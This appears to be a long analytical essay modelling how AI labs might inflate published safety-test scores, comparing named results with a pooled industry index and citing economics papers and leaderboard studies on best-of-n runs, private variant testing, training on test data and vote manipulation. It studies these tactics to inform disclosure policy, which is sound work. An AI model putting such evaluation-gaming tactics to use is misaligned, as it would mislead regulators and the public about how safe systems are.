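| 1 point | 0.06 | 0.31 | 4.98 | 3.42 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 points | 1.3 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| 10 points | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 7.5 | 6.6 |

In the first row, pooling makes A inflate five times as much, but five times almost nothing is still very little. The second row matters more, because an established lab with something left to prove inflates by 1.7 points and not 1.3. Rearranging a step in Yildirim's proof gives the exact condition for A to inflate more in an equally weighted index:

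σA / σB < ρσε² / [σε² + (1 − ρ²)σB²]

With the example numbers, A inflates more if its standard deviation is below 7.6 points at ρ = 0.9, or below 2.9 points at ρ = 0.5. If the labs are unrelated, A never inflates more, because it can't gain any credit from B.

Total inflation still falls in every row. An index that mixes old and new labs raises inflation somewhat for the established labs, but lowers it by more for the newcomers.

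### When pooling raises total inflation

Yildirim asks when hiding individual results would raise the workers' total effort. A publisher who wants little inflation can use the answers in reverse.

In the 2024 draft, Yildirim compares publishing both outputs with publishing a single weighted sum of them. If the cost of effort is quadratic, the sum never produces more total effort than publishing both outputs, whatever the weights (Proposition 3). It produces the same total effort when talents are perfectly correlated. The same is true with steeper costs if the market knows both workers equally well.

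A public pooled rating can produce more effort than publishing both outputs only if the marginal cost of effort rises at an increasing rate, the market knows one worker's talent more precisely than the other's, and their talents are almost perfectly correlated (Proposition 2). In Yildirim's example, the talents have standard deviations of 3 and 2 and a correlation of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the cost of effort x is x³/3. Publishing both outputs gives total effort of about 1.34. The best pooled rating gives the better-known worker's output 1.24 times the weight of the other's and raises total effort by about 0.02.

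Total effort rises because pooling evens out the two workers' incentives. The less-known worker's slope falls from 0.64 to 0.50 and the other's rises from 0.29 to 0.42, so their sum falls slightly. With a quadratic cost, that would reduce total effort. With the steeper cost, the less-known worker was already at a level where the cost of effort climbs sharply, so that worker cuts back less than the other adds. For labs, this would require an inflation cost that starts low and then climbs very steeply, and safety levels that move almost in step. Even then, a gain of 1.5% would be a weak argument against an index.

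The 2026 paper compares every kind of public rating, including ranks, totals and partial lists. Yildirim finds that when costs are equal, publishing every output produces more total effort than any public rating that hides something. This holds as long as talent follows a bell curve, even if the noise doesn't. It also doesn't depend on how unsure the market is about each worker or how their talents are related. Applied to safety results, this means that if the labs have equal stakes and inflation costs, publishing each lab's results by name leads to more total inflation than any other format that all readers see.

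The proof generalises the split into an average and a gap by breaking any set of correlated outputs into independent components and calculating the effort each produces when published. With equal costs, every component adds effort, so hiding any of them reduces the total. For n equal labs, one component is the average, which contributes s₊, and the other n − 1 are comparisons between labs, each of which contributes s₋.

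If effort is harder for some workers than for others, publishing some components can reduce total effort. Yildirim gives an example with three workers, the first of whom finds effort nine times easier than the others. At a correlation of 0.9, publishing everything produces total effort of 3.37, while the best public rating produces 4.61. That rating consists of the first worker's output with a small weight on the other two, plus the difference between those two. It hides most of the evidence that the market would otherwise use to judge the first worker, so the market relies more on that worker's own output.

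A badly weighted safety index could do the same. Suppose inflating results is nine times as hard for B as for A (k is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B), and ρ is 0.9.

| What the publisher prints | A's inflation | B's inflation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both results, named | 3.7 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| An index with equal weights | 3.3 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| An index with nine tenths of the weight on A | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

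The lopsided index is almost the same as A's own score, but there is no separate score for B to check it against. A publisher could easily create such an index by weighting labs by their number of users, if the biggest lab is also the best at gaming tests. Equal weights avoid the problem in this example. More generally, when labs have equal variances and correlations, an equally weighted index reduces every lab's slope, whatever that lab's costs.

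An employer who wants effort would therefore rarely choose a plain average. *The economics of career concerns in teamwork* (Yildirim, 2025) also finds that the best ratings generally differ from team output. For a publisher who wants less inflation, this is a reason to choose the plain average.

Pooling can also backfire when it combines different tests of the same lab. Arya and Mittendorf (2011), in *The Benefits of Aggregate Performance Metrics in the Presence of Career Concerns*, find that an aggregate measure can strengthen career incentives because it mixes measures that skill and effort affect differently. Suppose lab A takes two tests, each with a noise variance of 100. A can't inflate the first, which measures safety, but can easily inflate the second, which is unrelated to safety. If the publisher prints both results, readers ignore the second and A has no reason to inflate it. If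 the publisher prints only the average, readers can't separate the two. An extra point on the second test then raises their estimate of A's safety by a third of a point, so A inflates that test by 3.3 points. The average also explains only 0.33 of the variance in A's safety, compared with 0.50 for the first test alone. An index across labs works best when the labs' tests measure safety about equally well.

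All these results are for public ratings. Confidential ratings can produce more inflation than any public format. With a precise test (a noise variance of 25) and ρ = 0.5, the slope is 0.76 if everyone sees both named results. If A's customers privately receive A's score minus about 0.16 times B's, the slope for A is 0.82. Yildirim shows that no worker exerts more effort under the best public rating than under the best private ones, because a private rating can use a colleague's result in whatever way gives that worker the strongest incentive.

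### Luck that all the labs share

If all the labs take the same test, they will share some measurement error. A batch of badly written questions, for example, might raise or lower every score by several points. If τ (tau) is the correlation between the labs' measurement errors, the only change to the slope formulas is that σε² becomes σε²(1 + (n − 1)τ) in s₊ and σε²(1 − τ) in s₋. Shared error makes the average noisier because averaging doesn't remove it, but it makes the gap more precise because subtracting one score from another does.

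For two labs with ρ = 0.5:

| Noise correlation τ | Slope, named | Slope, pooled | Explained, named | Explained, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.467 | 0.30 | 0.533 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.473 | 0.273 | 0.509 | 0.409 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 0.8 | 0.584 | 0.227 | 0.519 | 0.341 |

Luck shared by all the labs widens the gap in inflation between separate and pooled publication. At τ = 0.8, labs inflate their results by 5.8 points when the results are published under their names and by 2.3 points when they are pooled. Shared luck also makes the index less informative, because readers can't tell whether a better score means the industry is safer or the test was easier.

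Shared luck can even reverse the earlier finding that a rival's named result reduces inflation. When τ equals ρ, B's result tells readers nothing about A that A's own result doesn't, and A's slope is 0.5, the same as if A were alone. When τ is higher than ρ, a good result for B is bad news about A, because it suggests that the test was easy. Readers then use B's score to subtract the shared luck from A's, which makes A's score more trustworthy and gives A more reason to raise it. In Yildirim's account of the model in Meyer and Vickers's *Performance Comparisons and Dynamic Incentives* (1997), comparisons weaken career incentives when colleagues mainly share talent and strengthen them when they mainly share luck.

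A publisher could remove the shared luck by running a reference model of known safety through the same test and adjusting every score by the reference model's error. Readers would learn more whether the results were published separately or pooled, but the labs would also inflate their scores more, as they do whenever a test improves. If τ = 0.5 and the adjustment removes all the shared luck without adding any of its own, the share of variance that index readers can explain rises from 0.375 to 0.56. Inflation rises from 2.5 points to 3.8 under pooling and from 5 points to 6.3 when each lab's results are published separately.

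## What it costs to inflate a result, and when that cost stops it

So far, the cost to a lab of inflating its result by x points has been kx²/2. The cost of the first fraction of a point is then close to zero, so every lab that gains from a higher score inflates at least a little, however high k is. For two unrelated labs whose results appear under their names, raising k from 0.1 to 1 cuts inflation from 5 points to 0.5, and raising it to 10 cuts inflation to 0.05.

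In practice, inflating a result probably also has a fixed cost, F, which is the same whether a lab adds one point or ten, and zero if it adds none. Somebody has to build the tools, a few people have to spend time on it and keep quiet, and one of them may talk.

### The fixed cost that stops inflation

A lab that inflates by x gains wsx from a higher estimate and pays F + kx²/2. Since F is the same for every x, the best amount is still ws/k. At that amount, the gain minus the rising part of the cost is

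ws × (ws/k) − (k/2) × (ws/k)² = w²s²/(2k)

The lab therefore inflates only if

F < w²s²/(2k)

As before, what readers expect makes no difference. (This threshold is derived from the model and is not a published finding.)

The threshold equals what a lab would spend on inflation if there were no fixed cost, so the costs per lab given earlier double as thresholds. With w = 1 and k = 0.1, they are:

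| Labs | Threshold, named | Threshold, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Two, ρ = 0 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| Two, ρ = 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| Two, ρ = 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Ten, ρ = 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.04 |

With two unrelated labs, a fixed cost of 0.5 stops inflation under an index but not when the publisher names the labs. If k is 1 instead of 0.1, the fixed cost needed to stop inflation falls to 0.031 under an index and 0.125 when the labs are named, so a fixed cost of 0.05 stops inflation only under an index.

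Pooling has a larger effect on whether labs inflate their results than on how much they inflate them, because the threshold depends on the square of the slope. Pooling two unrelated labs halves the slope but cuts the threshold to a quarter. Pooling ten labs at ρ = 0.5 cuts the threshold to about a twentieth, so even a small risk of embarrassment might stop inflation.

The threshold is also proportional to the square of the stake, w, which is what a lab gains from a good estimate. Doubling w quadruples the threshold, so if a government replaced two unrelated labs' named results with a pooled index but also doubled w, the two effects would exactly cancel.

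A fixed cost just below the threshold is worse for the labs than no fixed cost. At F = 1.2, two unrelated named labs still inflate their results by 5 points, and each incurs a total cost of 2.45, compared with 1.25 without the fixed cost. At F = 1.3, they stop inflating and incur no cost. A regulator that slowly tightens the rules could therefore raise the labs' costs for a while without reducing how much they inflate.

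Labs can also spread part of the fixed cost over several models. Tools that cost 2 aren't worth building in any case in the table if they work for only one release. If they work for five, they cost 0.4 per release, and named labs inflate in every row.

So far F has been the same under both forms of publication, but the risk of exposure probably differs. Outsiders can compare a named score with their own tests of that lab's model, but they can't do this with an index. Suppose a lab loses 10 if exposed, and the chance of exposure is 15% with named scores and 2% with an index. For two unrelated labs, F is then 1.5 with named scores, above the threshold of 1.25, so neither lab inflates. With an index, F is 0.2, below the threshold of 0.31, so both inflate by 2.5 points. In this case pooling causes the inflation. A publisher that pools results can avoid the problem by letting auditors see each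 lab's score.

### When readers can't tell which labs inflate cheaply

We have assumed so far that careful readers know k, the cost to each lab of inflating its result, so they can subtract the right number of points and aren't misled. In reality, they probably can't know k for every lab. It may be higher at a lab with strict managers and on-site auditors than at one whose team is very good at tests.

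*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies senders who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can go above that action. For a lab, the natural action is its score without inflation, and gaming ability is 1/k. Frankel and Kartik find that when senders have stronger incentives to take high actions, their actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

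Suppose half of all labs can't bring themselves to inflate at all (1/k = 0), and the other half find it twice as easy as before (1/k = 20). The average of 1/k is still 10, and its standard deviation is also 10. Inflation now varies between labs, and to readers this variation is extra noise. For a named lab with an unrelated rival, the slope becomes

s = σ² / [σ² + σε² + w²s² × Var(1/k)]

The slope appears on both sides because the more readers trust a score, the more gaming labs inflate it, which makes it less reliable. With the usual variances of 100, the two sides are equal at s = 0.453. Gaming labs then inflate their scores by 9.1 points, while honest labs don't inflate theirs. Readers subtract the average inflation of 4.5 points, so on average they underrate honest labs by 2.1 points and overrate gaming labs by the same amount.

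In a two-lab index, each lab's slope is 0.243, and gaming labs inflate by only 4.9 points. Less inflation also means less variation in inflation, so the index is a less noisy measure of the industry's average safety. The index explains about 49% of the variance in that average, while the named results explain about 45%. Setting σ², σε², w and the variance of 1/k all to 1 gives the same percentages.

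The figures in this example come from the model and use the best linear estimate, the straight line that predicts safety from scores with the smallest squared error. Frankel and Kartik make the same simplification in their later work. Readers who used Bayes' rule in full could predict safety somewhat better, for example by suspecting that a very high score comes from a lab that games its results. Labs would then no longer gain the same amount from every extra point.

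The outcome depends on which labs can easily inflate their safety results. The table gives the share of variance that readers can explain for two labs with unrelated safety levels.

| How inflation costs vary | Industry average, named | Industry average, pooled | Each lab, named | Each lab, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Independently for each lab | 45% | 49% | 45% | 24% |
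| Unpredictably, but always equal for both labs | 41% | 47% | 46% | 24% |
| Less safe labs tend to inflate more cheaply (correlation of 0.5) | 35% | 43% | 35% | 21% |
| Safer labs tend to inflate more cheaply (correlation of 0.5) | 57% | 55% | 57% | 27% |

In the three middle rows, pooling helps readers estimate average safety by 4 to 8 percentage points, but they lose more information than that about each lab. The gain shrinks as the labs' safety levels become more alike. If inflation costs vary independently and ρ is 0.5, readers can explain 56% of the variance in average safety with named results and 58% with a pooled index, and at ρ = 1 the two are equal.

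Frankel and Kartik's examples suggest why costs might follow different patterns. Online sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products, which resembles the fourth row. Well-prepared students often also have more help studying for the test, which resembles the last row. In that last case, inflation exaggerates real differences, so readers learn more than they would if nobody inflated, and naming the labs is better for every purpose. It isn't clear which row fits AI labs.

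*Muddled Information* also describes how showing the same actions to more observers can leave the existing ones worse informed. In the example with independent costs, if new readers double the stake, the share of average safety that readers can explain falls from 45% to 39% with names and from 49% to 45% with an index.

Readers could also deliberately respond less strongly to the scores. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models a decision maker, such as a search engine, that fixes in advance how strongly its decisions will depend on data that people can game. If all the variances are 1 and there is no test noise, a decision maker who always makes the best use of the latest data ends up with a slope of 0.68, meaning that its decision moves by 0.68 for each unit change in the data. Committing to 0.59 is better, even though the best response to the resulting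 data would be 0.74. Responding slightly less strongly than the data justify does almost no harm, and it reduces gaming enough to make the data noticeably more informative.

In that example, the commitment raises the share of variance explained from 68% to 71%. With the test noise in the labs example, it raises that share only from 45.3% to 45.6%. Frankel and Kartik show that the gain can be very large when the worst candidates are also the best at gaming. In an extreme case, ordinary use of the data is almost as bad as ignoring it, while the best commitment gives nearly perfect decisions.

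A single regulator could make such a commitment, but thousands of customers probably couldn't. Frankel and Kartik make this point about banks and credit scores, where any one bank that underused the data would fall behind its competitors. An index lowers the slope without anyone having to make a commitment.

### When two labs dispute the same fact

Suppose a regulator has to give a contract to lab A or lab B. Both labs know how much safer A is than B, and each reports a figure for that gap. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2022) analyses roughly this situation, with two senders who know the same fact and want opposite decisions. Each sender loses more by telling a bigger lie, whether or not it gets the decision it wants.

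Vaccari finds that some lying occurs in every equilibrium. In some equilibria the decision maker (here, the regulator) still always makes the right choice, but he rejects these as implausible because they rely on abrupt jumps in the decision maker's beliefs to deter senders from changing their reports. In the equilibria he keeps, each sender sometimes tells the truth and sometimes lies at random, so the regulator can't subtract a standard amount, as readers do in the main model. But it learns the exact truth whenever the two reports match, or differ but favour the same lab. If the reports conflict and the two senders are evenly matched, the regulator follows the more extreme report.

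The cost of lying does stop both labs from inflating their results here when one is much safer than the other, so lying is a problem mainly when the labs are close. Suppose the contract is worth 5 to each lab and k is 0.1. A lie of 10 points then costs 5, so neither lab would lie by more than 10 points. If A is really 12 points safer, B would have to lie by 12 points just to claim a tie, which would cost more than the contract is worth. A then doesn't need to exaggerate, so both labs tell the truth.

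This cross-checking requires the regulator to see both reports. In the older models that Vaccari contrasts with his own, a firm considering entering a market sees only the price that results from its rivals' combined output, which is much like seeing only an index. Named results may also encourage honesty because, according to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, one sender's openness can, under some conditions, make the others more open when falsifying information is costly.

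But Vaccari shows that when the parties can falsify evidence, a court that investigates for itself can be better at learning the truth than one that relies on the two sides to present the evidence. For AI, this is an argument for independent testing. The comparison with labs is loose, because a lab knows its own model much better than its rival's, and real test results depend partly on chance.

### How cheap inflation is for AI developers

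Several recent studies measure what it takes to raise a model's rank on a public leaderboard. These leaderboards rank ability, not safety, so how far the findings apply to safety results depends on how the results are inflated.

The simplest way to inflate a result is to take the test more than once and publish the best score. In the model, luck has a standard deviation of 10 points. A lab that tests the same AI model twice and keeps the better score gains 5.6 points on average, more than the 5 points of inflation in the main example. Ten runs gain about 15 points, and 27 runs about 20. The tenth run adds only half a point, so each extra point takes more runs than the last, in line with the model's assumption. This would work just as well on a safety test.

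*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Users of this leaderboard vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. Using data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models, Singh and colleagues found that the leaderboard let some developers test several versions in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025.

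To see how much this helps, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, note that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap may be pure luck, though luck is enough for this method to work. Simulations by Singh and colleagues also show a gain from private testing, but their paper gives inconsistent figures for it, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

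The fixed cost to developers was probably close to zero, because the platform allowed private testing and its users judged the models for free. But access was very uneven. The startup Reka had one private version on the leaderboard, and academic labs had none. Readers who didn't know this couldn't subtract the right amount for each developer, which is the problem Frankel and Kartik describe. The developers with the most access were also some of the strongest, so the last row of the earlier table may be the closest match for ability. This is little evidence about whether the safest labs could also inflate their results at the lowest cost.

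As *The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses, most of its team works at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Leaderboard Hacking* that people dispute the extent of the problems the audit reports. The audit relied on data about individual models, which outsiders wouldn't have if the publisher released only an average, so the fixed cost may be lower under an index.

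A developer can also openly enter copies of a model. Hays and colleagues show that this helps when the model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first, because each copy is another attempt at first place. Leaderboards are close enough for this to matter. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the top model on Arena beat the one in 20th place in only 58% of contests.

Hays and colleagues propose lowering the reward for extra entries instead of raising their cost. Each developer has to rank its own models, and if the votes disagree with that ranking, all the models in question get the lowest of their scores, so a lucky copy can't pull ahead of the original. They prove that the most a developer can gain from entering copies shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so four times as many votes halve it. A publisher of safety results could do something similar by making each lab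 say in advance which run will count.

Training on the test questions, or on very similar ones, is another way to inflate a score that would also work on safety tests. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% lifted the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. Some of this gain may be real skill at the kind of question Arena users ask, but a reader of the score would expect a broader improvement.

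The number of datasets in a benchmark that a developer has to train on to come first depends on how the publisher combines the results. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculated the smallest such number for each model on a leaderboard. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 tasks, the median was 13 tasks if the leaderboard used average scores and 22 if it used the mean win rate, which is the average share of rivals that a model beats on each task. On MMLU, which has 57 subjects, the medians were 16 and 44.5.

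Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a dataset costs the same however much it raises the score. If first place on BIG-Bench Hard were worth 100 and each dataset cost 6 to train on, the median developer would have to spend 78 to top a ranking by average score and 132 to top one by mean win rate, so only the first would be worth the money. Mean win rate is harder to inflate because a model can't do better on a task than beat every rival, whereas large gains on a few tasks can raise an average a lot. Training on more datasets also raises the chance of detection. This finding is about combining several tests of one model, so it doesn't weaken the earlier case for a plain average across labs. But a publisher that intends to name the labs, and combines several safety tests into one score for each, might prefer the mean win rate.

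Some ways of inflating a result depend on users' votes and wouldn't work on a safety test with fixed questions and marking. Fleisig and colleagues used about 100,000 past votes on 55 models to simulate three of them: voting dishonestly, choosing questions that suit one model, and entering copies of unrelated models that hurt that model's rivals. Each method raised some models by 15 to 20 places, and all three together by up to 45. Moving up two or three places often took dishonest votes equal to less than 2% of the total. Here too, bigger jumps took more votes, and they worked for fewer models.

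A result can be overstated without any effort to inflate it. When many models take the same test, the top score probably reflects luck as well as ability. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this overstates the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test with 500 tasks, two models shared the lead at 79.2%, and the estimated overstatement was 0.9 points. The top score on that test rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

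Private test questions don't remove this bias, because it comes from luck, not cheating. Readers in the model already correct for it by moving their estimate only part of the way towards a surprising score, but readers who take the top score at face value don't correct for it. An average across all labs avoids the bias that comes from ranking them, because it doesn't single out a top score. But if every lab submits the best of several runs, the average rises by as much as a typical lab's score does.

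## What pooling does to real safety work

In the model so far, a lab can raise its result only by inflating it. A lab can also make its model safer, for example by training it for longer to refuse dangerous requests. Let e be the number of points it adds this way, and let q now stand for the safety the model would have without this work:

y = q + e + x + ε

Real work costs the lab ce²/2, and readers can't see it any more than they can see inflation. An extra point of real work therefore raises the estimate by s, exactly as an extra point of inflation does, and the lab chooses

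e = ws/c and x = ws/k

The ratio of real work to inflation is k/c, whatever the slope, so pooling cuts both in the same proportion. (These formulas, and the ones below that carry no source, follow from the model and are not published findings.)

Suppose real work and inflation take the same effort, with c and k both at 0.1, and ρ is 0.5. Labs that report under their own names add 4.7 points each of real safety and inflation. Under an index, they add 3 points of each. Compared with separate reporting, the index reduces inflation by 1.7 points but also leaves every model 1.7 points less safe.

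Making inflation harder works better. If the publisher names each lab and better auditing doubles k, inflation falls to 2.3 points, lower than under the index, and real work stays at 4.7. Having an auditor certify real work also helps, because readers then raise their estimate by a full point for each extra certified point, instead of by s. A lab whose work is fully certified does 10 points of real work whether results are published separately or pooled.

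Pooling can reduce inflation more than it reduces real work if inflation has a fixed cost and real work doesn't. At ρ = 0.5, a fixed cost of 0.5 stops inflation under an index but not when the publisher names the labs. Labs then do 3 points of real work and no inflation under the index, compared with 4.7 points of each when they are named. Their models are still less safe under the index.

### When weaker incentives are better

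Whether the loss of real work matters more than the drop in inflation depends on how much the work is worth. Let V be the value to society of one point of real safety, on the same scale as the stake w. Society gains Ve and bears the cost of both the work and the inflation. (This leaves out the lab's gain from a better estimate, on the assumption that it comes at somebody else's expense, such as a rival's.) With w = 1 and equal costs, the net benefit per lab is

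(Vs − s²) / k

which is highest when s = V/2.

For two unrelated labs, the slope is 0.5 with separate disclosure and 0.25 with an index. If V is 1, the best slope is 0.5, so separate disclosure is ideal, with a net benefit of 2.5 per lab compared with 1.9 for the index. If V is 0.5, the best slope is 0.25, so the index is ideal, with a net benefit of 0.6 per lab. Separate disclosure then gives no net benefit, because the 5 points of extra safety are worth 2.5 and the lab spends 1.25 on the work and 1.25 on inflation. The two forms are equally good at V = 0.75.

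When the costs differ, the best slope is V times k/(k + c). The fraction k/(k + c) is also the share of a lab's added points that comes from real work. The table is for two unrelated labs with w = 1.

| Cost of inflation relative to real work (k/c) | Real work's share of added points | Best slope | Naming is better if V is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 20% | 0.2V | 1.88 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5V | 0.75 |
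| 4 | 80% | 0.8V | 0.47 |

If a point of safety is worth twice as much to society as a point of reputation is to a lab, naming is better in every row. That ratio seems plausible for AI, since accidents can hurt people who never chose to use the product. But a lab with a lot of revenue at stake may value its reputation very highly, and a higher w favours the index. Inflation may also do harm beyond its cost, because some readers believe it. If each point of inflation does harm worth D, the best slope with equal costs falls to (V − D)/2.

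Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, reach a similar formula for a different reason. In their model, the designer of an AI benchmark decides how much weight to give each test item, and a lab then decides what to spend on improving its model. There is no inflation. The designer holds back because labs dislike risk, and a noisy test makes the reward for their spending risky. For a single item, the best weight is

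(value of the item) × M / (M + r × noise variance)

where M is how easily the lab can improve on the item and r is how much it dislikes risk. With M at 10 (equivalent to c = 0.1), a noise variance of 100 and r at 0.1, the best weight is half the item's value. Safety tests are noisy and labs can also inflate them, so both reasons for weaker incentives may apply at once.

"Real work" also covers many activities, and labs will prefer the ones that raise the score most cheaply. Haupt and colleagues estimated the cheapest way to improve a small language model on each item in OLMES, a standard set of ability tests. It was supervised fine-tuning (further training on worked examples) for half the items, reinforcement learning for a third, and more of the initial training for only 14%. They conclude that weighting the items equally would steer labs towards whatever fine-tuning can fix. The same could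 happen with a safety test, whether or not the publisher names the labs.

*Incentives in Markets, Firms and Governments* (Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian, 2003) argues for deliberately weak incentives for teachers. If teachers sold their services individually to parents based on past test scores, they would work hard, but they would also teach to the test, pick the strongest pupils and sometimes cheat. Grouping teachers into schools makes it harder for parents to see what each one contributed. A teacher who raises scores then shares the gain in reputation with her colleagues, so she has less reason either to work hard or to game the scores.

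Evidence from schools suggests that score inflation can make up most of the response to test-based incentives. In a randomised trial in rural Kenya, teachers earned rewards based on their pupils' test scores. Scores rose, but teachers didn't come to school more often, set more homework or change how they taught. They held more test preparation sessions, and their pupils' advantage disappeared after the programme ended. In Chicago, stronger incentives raised scores in mathematics and reading, but state-run exams showed no comparable gain. British league tables, which name each school, were associated with better results on national exams but not on international ones.

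If safety results work like the Kenyan scores, labs are in the top row of the table or worse. But weak incentives also had a downside in Kenya, where teachers were absent 20% of the time. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend the weakest incentives for work where customers can't easily judge quality and where effort matters relatively little. AI safety meets the first condition but almost certainly not the second.

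### Whether pooling can make labs work harder

Pooling might also strengthen the incentive for real work. *The Benefits of Aggregate Performance Metrics in the Presence of Career Concerns* describes an effect in which people work harder under a combined measure because employers mistake some of their effort for skill.

*Ralph's Implicit Incentives*, a teaching note adapted from that paper, gives a numerical example. Ralph manages two products. The first depends twice as much on his skill as the second, and the second depends twice as much on his effort as the first. Employers pay for skill because they expect it to last. If they see the output of each product, they judge him mainly by the first, where extra effort shows less. If they see only the total, they can't separate the two products' output, and some of his effort looks like skill. Solving the note's equations gives an effort of 0.36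 with separate figures and 0.43 with the total.

The result reverses if the first product depends twice as much as the second on both skill and effort. Ralph's effort is then 0.45 with separate figures and still 0.43 with the total. Employers now give the most weight to the product where his effort shows most, so combining the figures only loses information.

The opposing case is that members of a group free-ride on its reputation. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, points out that if outsiders could observe nothing about individual members' past behaviour, no member would have a reason to maintain the group's reputation. An index of many labs comes close to that condition. With ten labs at ρ = 0.5, it cuts both real work and inflation by about four fifths.

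Tirole also shows how a bad reputation can last. In his main example, employers give the more valuable job only to people they trust not to be corrupt. They judge each person by an incomplete individual record and by the past behavior of the whole group. A single bout of corruption can leave the group corrupt for good. New members arrive with clean records, but employers can't tell them from the old ones, so honesty isn't worthwhile for them and they become corrupt too. The linear model of labs can't produce this trap, because an extra point in that model is worth the same whatever readers already think. But if customers avoided the whole industry once the index fell below some level, a careful new lab might gain nothing from its care.

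One remedy in Tirole's paper is for the group to police itself. Car buyers don't know who built their car, but the manufacturer does and can fire people who do poor work. An industry body could likewise look at every lab's result, publish only the average and expel labs that do badly. Labs would then have a reason to exaggerate their results to the body instead of the public, so this helps only if the body is better than the public at catching inflated results.

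Whether pooling weakens or strengthens the incentive to do real safety work depends on whether all the pooled results respond to effort and to underlying quality in the same proportions. If they do, readers of the index have no reason to confuse the two, and pooling only spreads the credit for each lab's work across all the labs, which encourages free-riding. If the proportions differ, readers may mistake effort for quality, which can make up for the lost credit. When every lab takes the same safety test, the proportions are probably similar, so free-riding is the more likely result. An index that mixes different tests could strengthen the incentive to do real work, but the same confusion would also reward inflating results, as in the earlier example of a lab with one honest test and one it could game.

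Yildirim is more hopeful about shared reputations, and argues that organisations can use them to strengthen incentives by helping team members cooperate, limiting outside competition for individuals and grouping talented people together. An employer can do these things for a team, but a publisher can hardly do them for competing companies.

Pooling doesn't weaken the incentive for safety research that helps every lab equally. Suppose A finds a training method that makes both labs' models one point safer, and readers don't know where it came from. The average rises by a full point and the gap between the labs stays the same, so readers' estimate of A rises by s₊ (0.6 at ρ = 0.5) under either form of publication. If this research costs as much as private safety work, each lab does 6 points of it whether results are published separately or as an index, while private work falls from 4.7 points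 to 3 under the index. Pooling therefore makes research that others can use a larger share of real safety work. This depends on labs caring about their own standing as well as their lead, because a lab that cares only about its lead gains nothing from shared research under either form.

### Reasons for safety work that don't depend on publication

A lab may gain from being safer even if no reader notices, because it has fewer accidents, lawsuits and angry customers. If each point of real safety saves the lab h, real work becomes

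e = (ws + h)/c

and inflation doesn't change. With h at 0.2, ρ at 0.5 and the usual costs, named labs do 6.7 points of real work and 4.7 of inflation, and pooled labs do 5 and 3. Pooling now improves the mix, though it still costs 1.7 points of safety.

The best slope with equal costs falls to (V − h)/2, where V is the value to society, including the lab's own savings, h. For two unrelated labs with V = 1, separate disclosure is ideal if h is zero, and an index is ideal if h is 0.5. If the lab bore the full cost of its accidents, h would equal V and the best slope would be zero. Publishing results would still inform readers, but any extra effort it caused would be wasteful.

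*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models where such savings come from. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, which benefits every firm, and then bargains with each firm over a fee. Before the firms compete for customers, each can pay for more safety training on its own copy, which benefits only that firm. The firms bear the cost of accidents, and the provider gains from safety only through higher fees.

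Tsoy finds that firms do more private safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each gains partly at its rivals' expense. The excess is about 15% under Tsoy's formulas for two firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and whose accident costs halve when safety training doubles. This isn't necessarily too much for society. Even on a measure that adds consumers' gains from the product to industry profit but leaves out the harm accidents do to them, two firms never overinvest, and five do so only if their products' similarity is above about 0.59.

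The provider, by contrast, may do too little training, because its training helps all the firms at once but bargaining gives it only part of what they gain. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but one-to-one bargaining doesn't lead to that. When the provider does more, the firms cut their own training by an equivalent amount until they do none, so total safety never falls.

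In this model, the firms' shared training comes from a single provider. Tsoy doesn't model research that providers share with each other. An appendix sketches a market with several providers and suggests that competition would lower their fees without changing anyone's safety investment. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider doesn't change investment either, because the provider passes the cost on in its fees.

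For labs, this suggests that h is above zero but well below V. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where customers' losses are probably an even smaller part of the total harm. Before agreeing on a fee, the firms in Tsoy's model also know how much safety training the provider has done. If there were several providers and firms had only a pooled index, the firms couldn't pay more for the safer AI model, so pooling would reduce h as well as the slope.

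## Whether labs take part, and whether an index stays pooled

So far, every lab's result has reached readers, either under its name or as part of an average, and labs could choose only how much to inflate it. In practice, a lab can often choose whether readers see its result. To isolate that choice, suppose an independent institute measures and signs each score, so a lab can withhold its score but can't change it. A point in readers' estimate is still worth 1 to a lab, and scores measure safety exactly unless an example includes noise.

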